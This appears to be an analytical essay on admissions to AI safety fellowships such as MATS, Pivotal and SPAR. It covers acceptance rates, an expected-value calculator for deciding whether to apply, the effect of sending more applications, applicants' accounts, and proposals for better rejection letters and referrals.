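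Mentors' ratings may not settle this, even though two of the four things they rate are knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall factor accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the four ratings. Fellows may really be strong or weak in all four areas, or mentors may form one general impression that affects every rating. If mentors are doing the latter, a high rating for AI safety knowledge may mean only that the mentor was happy with the fellow's experiments.

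One pattern is in Habryka's favor. In all three rounds studied, fellows with higher coding scores got lower ratings for commitment to the mission (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). We'd expect this if MATS were admitting strong coders who cared less about AI risk, but also if it admitted weaker coders only when they were unusually committed, so the pattern can't show that commitment has fallen over time.

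### Research skill or understanding of AI risk?

Simon Lermen, a fellow in Summer 2023 and Summer 2025, partly agreed with Habryka. Some people in the later round seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it. Lermen guessed that quality had fallen slightly. The earlier round had more very incompetent people, but also more especially impressive ones.

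One commenter replying to Lermen suggested how both sides could be partly right. Early rounds may have selected for interest in a niche field and admitted people with a wide range of ability, while later rounds selected for coding skill, which raised the average but brought in fewer exceptional people. If a few exceptional researchers account for most of the field's progress, the early rounds could have achieved more despite their lower average. The commenter called this mostly armchair reasoning, but it matches what Lermen saw.

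Another possible explanation is that as MATS adds larger rounds, newcomers with less background make up more of each one. The first rounds could draw on people who had been interested in AI safety for years, and many of them have now applied. This shift could lower the average understanding of AI risk without anyone gaming the selection, even if MATS got better at choosing.

MATS reports that the share of applicants with doctoral-level education rose from 20% to 28% between Summer 2024 and Winter 2026. This fits Kidd's account of rising technical ability, but someone can earn a doctorate in machine learning without thinking about AI risk.

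People who favor technical skill argue that senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out, that the research now needs more complicated engineering, and that someone can build useful tools for it without worrying about extinction. The main reply is that motivation affects what people do after the fellowship. Someone who doesn't care about the risks has little reason to turn down a better-paid job making AI more capable, and a program for people early in their careers has few ways to influence where they go besides choosing motivated people. This is a strong objection to judging MATS only by research output, although pride in the work or curiosity might also keep people in safety research.

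A mentor may care most about finishing the current project, while MATS has to consider the fellow's whole career. The central score for the Empirical track in Summer 2026 had no separate component for understanding AI risk, though MATS assessed applicants' engagement with AI safety in other ways.

Lermen suggested testing applicants, without access to the internet or a language model, on basic questions such as why an AI trained by trial and error might seek power. One commenter thought that applicants could easily prepare for such questions. Preparation would be less of a problem if MATS tested fellows anonymously at the end of each round, when they would gain nothing from a high score. After a few rounds, the results would show whether Habryka is right about what fellows understand.

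## How do the figures affect what applicants expect and do?

Pivotal worries that strong candidates see an acceptance rate of 3.5%, take it as their own chance of getting in and don't apply. It also worries that others ignore the rate and apply when they have better uses for their time, though it thinks this is rare. Nobody knows how often strong candidates are put off, because there is no record of people who never apply.

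### Pivotal's calculator

In *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?*, Pivotal treats an application as a bet and offers a calculator for its expected value:

Expected value = chance of acceptance × (fellowship pay + intangible value − forgone income) + £10 − cost of applying

Fellowship pay is the stipend (£6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows) plus about £1,500 for travel, accommodation and meals. Intangible value covers everything else a fellow gains, such as contacts, mentoring and the good their research might do. Forgone income is what they would otherwise have earned during the fellowship. The £10 is for information, since even rejected applicants learn something about their fit. The cost of applying is the number of hours it takes multiplied by what an hour is worth to the applicant.

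Pivotal gives inputs for two invented applicants. The last two columns follow from them.

| Applicant | Chance | Pay | Intangible value | Forgone income | Cost of applying | Expected value | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate, 4 hours | 2% | £7,500 | £8,000 | £3,000 | £80 | +£180 | 0.6% |
| Professional, 3 hours | 10% | £7,500 | £10,000 | £16,000 | £180 | −£20 | 11.3% |
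| Professional, 2 hours | 10% | £7,500 | £10,000 | £16,000 | £120 | +£40 | 7.3% |
| Professional as senior fellow, 3 hours | 10% | £9,500 | £10,000 | £16,000 | £180 | +£180 | 4.9% |

The undergraduate should apply despite a chance of acceptance well below the base rate, because the fellowship pays more than part-time work and the form takes little time. The professional is five times as likely to be accepted but would give up £16,000 for something worth £17,500, so an hour more or less spent on the form determines whether applying is worthwhile.

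Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* that Pivotal has since shortened its form, partly because of what the calculator showed about applicants' time. Applying to three mentors could take five and a half hours under the old estimates and should now take at most two and a half.

### How much rests on the intangible value?

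Pivotal calls the intangible value the largest driver of the result and says it is very hard to estimate. The undergraduate would still gain £20 by applying if that value were zero. The professional would break even if it were £10,200 and gain £980 if it were £20,000. If it were £8,500 or less, the fellowship would be worth no more to the professional than the job, and applying would not be worthwhile at any acceptance rate.

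Pivotal also suggests that people who consider AI safety the most pressing problem might value contributing to it at tens of thousands of pounds. If the professional values it at £30,000, they should apply even with a 0.8% chance of acceptance. So two people with the same job and the same chance can reach opposite conclusions about whether to apply, and anyone who already wants to apply can easily choose a value that justifies it.

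It is easy to overestimate how much good an applicant does by getting in, because they take a place that someone else would have filled. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* models this for people changing careers. Suppose a program has K places and N applicants, always picks the best, and can't tell applicants in advance where they stand. Suppose also that applicants' usefulness has an average of μ and follows an exponential distribution, in which very high values are rare. One more applicant then raises the total usefulness of the people accepted by μK/N on average. Since the chance of getting in is K/N, this works out to μ per successful applicant, however many people apply.

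With Pivotal's 25 places and roughly 800 applicants, the average fellow in this model is about 4.4 times as useful as the average applicant, but adds only as much as one average applicant. Someone who valued a typical fellow's research at £8,000 should therefore enter about £1,800. That figure would be higher if a few applicants were far better than everyone else, since losing one of them would set the program back much more. Nobody has measured whether the model or this alternative is closer to the truth.

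In Pivotal's examples, applicants also risk only a few hours. *Advice to pivot* considers a software engineer who takes six months of unpaid leave to look for a job in AI safety. If the attempt fails, the engineer has used up $25,000 that could have been donated to AI safety organizations. A low acceptance rate matters much more to someone in that position, and it makes sense to apply to a few places before quitting.

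Programs don't face these downsides, and a larger pool gives them more people to choose from. Pivotal offers $1,000 to anyone who recommends a person it accepts, and it ends its post by telling readers to apply if "don't apply" feels wrong. That advice may well be right for most readers, but Pivotal has an interest in getting more applications.

### Objections to the calculator

One commenter who had been put off by the low rates replied that the case against applying was stronger than Pivotal's model suggested. The commenter argued that people looking for work often apply to as many positions as they have energy for, so the alternative to applying for a fellowship is applying for something else. Pivotal answered that its model's value for an hour already accounts for this, and that what someone would do during the fellowship matters more, since the fellowship lasts over 100 times as long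 as the application.

The first part of that answer is true only if applicants value their time correctly. Before costs, the undergraduate's four hours have an expected value of £260, or £65 an hour. If another application would bring £100 an hour and the undergraduate has energy for only one, they should choose that one, even though both are worth making on their own. The £20 an hour in Pivotal's example looks more like a wage than the value of the best alternative use of that time.

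Pivotal accepted another objection, that applicants should also count the intangible benefits of whatever they would do instead. If the professional's current job provides £1,500 worth of experience and contacts, the ordinary fellowship is no better than staying.

The commenter also pointed out that rejections are demotivating and usually come without feedback. Programs with better odds give applicants more interviews, which teach them more, and may produce several offers to compare at once. Pivotal thought the information was worth too little to change most results. It agreed that the distress was real but suggested including it in the hourly value, so that someone who hates applying might use £200. At that rate, the undergraduate's expected value falls to −£540. But a rejection can hurt as much after a short form as after a long one, so subtracting a fixed amount per rejection might be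 more realistic. With a 98% chance of rejection, the undergraduate should not apply if that amount is more than about £184.

The commenter's remaining objection was that chances are probably very uneven, with some applicants having a good chance and most having almost none. The MATS data partly support this. For people who selected the Empirical track in Summer 2026, *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives the share whom at least one mentor ranked. From the lowest-scoring fifth to the highest, the shares were 0.9%, 2.7%, 3.0%, 8.4% and 28.7%. The average was 8.7%, so four fifths of applicants belonged to groups with below-average chances. (The accompanying text gives the top tenth a chance of 60–70%, which is impossible, because that would be more people than mentors ranked in the whole top fifth.)

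If Pivotal's applicants differed as much, its overall acceptance rate of 3.5% would mean a chance of about 0.4% for the weakest fifth and 11.5% for the strongest fifth. Applying would then be worthwhile for the undergraduate unless they were in the weakest fifth, while the professional would barely break even if they were in the strongest fifth.

Applicants don't know which fifth they are in, though, and may not be able to tell from their test scores. yeedrag got full marks on the MATS coding test but no offer. A later applicant got in with 435 out of 600 on a different MATS test, which seemed to be near the bottom of the scores people reported online. Even in the top fifth, 71% of applicants appeared on no mentor's list, so strong candidates should expect most of their applications to fail.

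### Does it help to send more applications?

SPAR advises people to apply to many projects and cites figures from Fall 2025 in support. People who sent more applications were more likely to get a place, but the increase was much smaller than it would have been if each application had the same chance and the outcomes were independent.

| Projects applied to | Assumed average | Share who got a place | Share expected if outcomes were independent |
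|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1.5 | 13% | 13% (used to set the chance) |
| 3–5 | 4 | 20% | 31% |
| 6–10 | 8 | 33% | 52% |

The 13% implies that each application has about an 8.9% chance of acceptance. Four independent applications would all fail 69% of the time and eight would all fail 48% of the time, so the chance of at least one acceptance is 31% with four applications and 52% with eight.

A person's chances on different SPAR applications are correlated, even though SPAR evaluates each application separately. Every mentor sees the same background, so someone who lacks the experience one mentor wants will often lack what the next one wants too. The sixth application is also likely to be weaker than the first, because people start with the projects that suit them best and have less time for each extra set of questions.

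Applicants chose how many projects to apply to, so the figures don't show what would happen if the same person sent more applications. People who sent eight may have been more committed, and there is a slight hint of this in the figures. The share who got a place rose by about 2.8 percentage points per application between the first two groups and by 3.3 between the last two. If correlated outcomes and weaker extra applications were the only factors, each additional application should help less than the one before. The difference is weak evidence, though, because the assumed averages are rough.

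In American medicine, by contrast, people who failed to get a residency (a hospital training post) reported applying to more programs than those who succeeded. *Applying to multiple specialties*, from the American Medical Association, cites this finding from a survey of people seeking residencies in 2024–25. Weaker candidates may have applied more widely to protect themselves. SPAR could publish how each group did on its first-choice project to check whether its stronger candidates applied more widely. If people with six to ten applications also did better there, they were probably stronger to begin with.

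Which projects applicants choose may matter as much as how many they choose. Some SPAR projects draw far more applications than others, so applying to several famous mentors may help an applicant less than applying to one project that few people have noticed. SPAR labels projects with fewer applications, but it warns that the label attracts people and the places can fill quickly.

On its page *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*, MATS told Winter 2026 applicants to apply to every stream that interested them, but by Autumn 2026, according to one successful applicant, it was advising that applying to more streams didn't help much. *Stream–applicant matching* covers the 108 people who accepted offers for Summer 2026. Of the 90 who had listed the stream they joined, 66 had put it in their top three and 24 had put it lower. If those 24 had applied only to their top three, they might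 have missed out, or they might have written better applications to those streams.

### What applicants report

yeedrag's 22 hours on MATS included four on the general form, 13 on stream applications, two on the coding test and three on a work test. Across all seven programs, yeedrag spent about 60 hours. SPAR first sent yeedrag a rejection, which surprised the two mentors who had done the interviews. The rejection turned out to rest on a misunderstanding of the selection process, and yeedrag got a place after contacting Kairos.

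One successful Autumn 2026 applicant spent 35 to 40 hours applying to MATS. They applied to nine streams and were rejected by eight. Their CV listed no machine-learning experience, but they joined a stream run by OpenAI's safety team. They later recommended applying to three to five streams and thought a similar applicant would need about 24 hours: two for the first form, 16 for tests and stream applications, and six for interviews.

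Most applicants don't reach the time-consuming later stages. If applicants advanced at the same rates as in MATS Summer 2026, an application process that takes 24 hours to complete in full would take the average applicant about nine hours. Stronger applicants should expect to spend more time, but by the time they reach those stages they know that their chances have improved.

Another applicant had a very different experience in Summer 2024, when 12 mentors interviewed them and five made offers. MATS had rejected this person in earlier rounds. They had wondered whether they should have applied to more mentors, but concluded that their lack of AI safety research experience had probably mattered more. These are only a few people's accounts, and people who get in may be more eager to write about it.

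Long runs of rejections are common even among people who eventually succeed. An anonymous applicant writing as Ávila listed 18 rejections from jobs and internships, many in AI safety, and later reported about nine more rejections and three acceptances. Someone with an independent 5% chance of acceptance each time would get 18 rejections in a row about 40% of the time. Such a run is weak evidence of whether a person's chance is 5% or somewhat lower, though it would be surprising at 20%.

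Some people respond by applying less. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes concentrating on applications for about seven months, then switching to offering existing projects specific help. It recommends this switch to people who can motivate themselves and have savings, on the theory that organizations prefer to hire someone whose work they have already seen. The advice is plausible because hiring managers put so much trust in having worked with a candidate. But commenters pointed out that many people can't afford to work for free, and that inexperienced volunteers can do harm in policy work. One commenter suggested that people spend about 80% of their time on projects and 20% on applications, which at least keeps a paid position possible.

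### Publishing who gets in

The MATS fellow who gave the symposium's first spotlight talk complained that many fellowships seem impossible to get into. If people believe the odds are 10,000 to one when they are really 1,000 to one, some good candidates won't apply. A representative of GovAI, an AI governance research center, told Ávila that applying was probably not worth it.

Both wanted programs to publish more about the people they accept, such as their education and experience. Pivotal already points applicants to its past fellows and says that people who resemble them probably have a much better chance than the base rate. But it warns against relying on this too much, because its fellows have ranged from first-semester undergraduates to software engineers with decades of experience.

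A commenter on Ávila's post objected that such profiles could discourage suitable applicants. If most successful candidates have doctorates, readers will assume they need one, even if the employer gives doctorates no weight and wants skills that people with doctorates often have. Others thought a short explanation would solve this.

The more basic problem is that a profile of fellows doesn't show how common each background was among applicants. If half of a program's fellows and half of its applicants have doctorates, people with doctorates get in at the same rate as everyone else. If only a tenth of applicants have one, they get in at nine times the rate. Acceptance rates by background would be more useful than profiles, though even these could mislead someone who has the required skills but not the degree. *Advice to pivot* asks employers to publish the number of people at each stage, by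 track and seniority, and to give rejected applicants a rough rank, such as the top quarter.

### Rejection letters and referrals

The 2026 review of rejection letters divides rejected applicants into near misses, people who need more training, people who applied to the wrong kind of program, and long shots. Almost every letter includes the same advice to apply again, whichever group the applicant is in. This is reasonable advice for near misses, and at MATS returning applicants do better than first-time applicants. But it may waste the time of someone better suited to operations than research. Nearly half of the letters recommend BlueDot's courses, which are of little use to people who have already taken them.

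Some programs send more informative rejection letters. ML4Good has seven versions of its letter and invites overqualified applicants to teach. Constellation describes what successful applicants did well. MATS sends different letters at different stages, and one person who reached the third stage received detailed comments on their work test, many of them written by a language model. The review recommends that every program have at least two letters, one for near misses and one for people who need much more training. This would take little work if the program had already ranked its applicants, but no one seems to have tested whether better letters keep people in the field.

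Programs could also refer applicants they narrowly reject to other programs. The fellow who complained about the aura of impossibility proposed a letter of recommendation that would list a rejected applicant's strengths and weaknesses, explain why there was no place, and suggest that other programs fast-track them. The 63 people on the MATS waitlist in Summer 2026 would be obvious candidates. Other programs would save time on screening if they trusted the first program's judgment.

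The review also discusses a shared database of rejected applicants, which would cover more people than letters but carries a risk Ávila had raised earlier, that one bad performance could affect every later application. For that reason, Ávila was happy for organizations to share an applicant's CV, but not test results or evaluations. Letters would be safer, since programs would write them only for people they wanted to recommend, and applicants could decide where to send them. If letters became common, however, programs might hold the lack of one against applicants.
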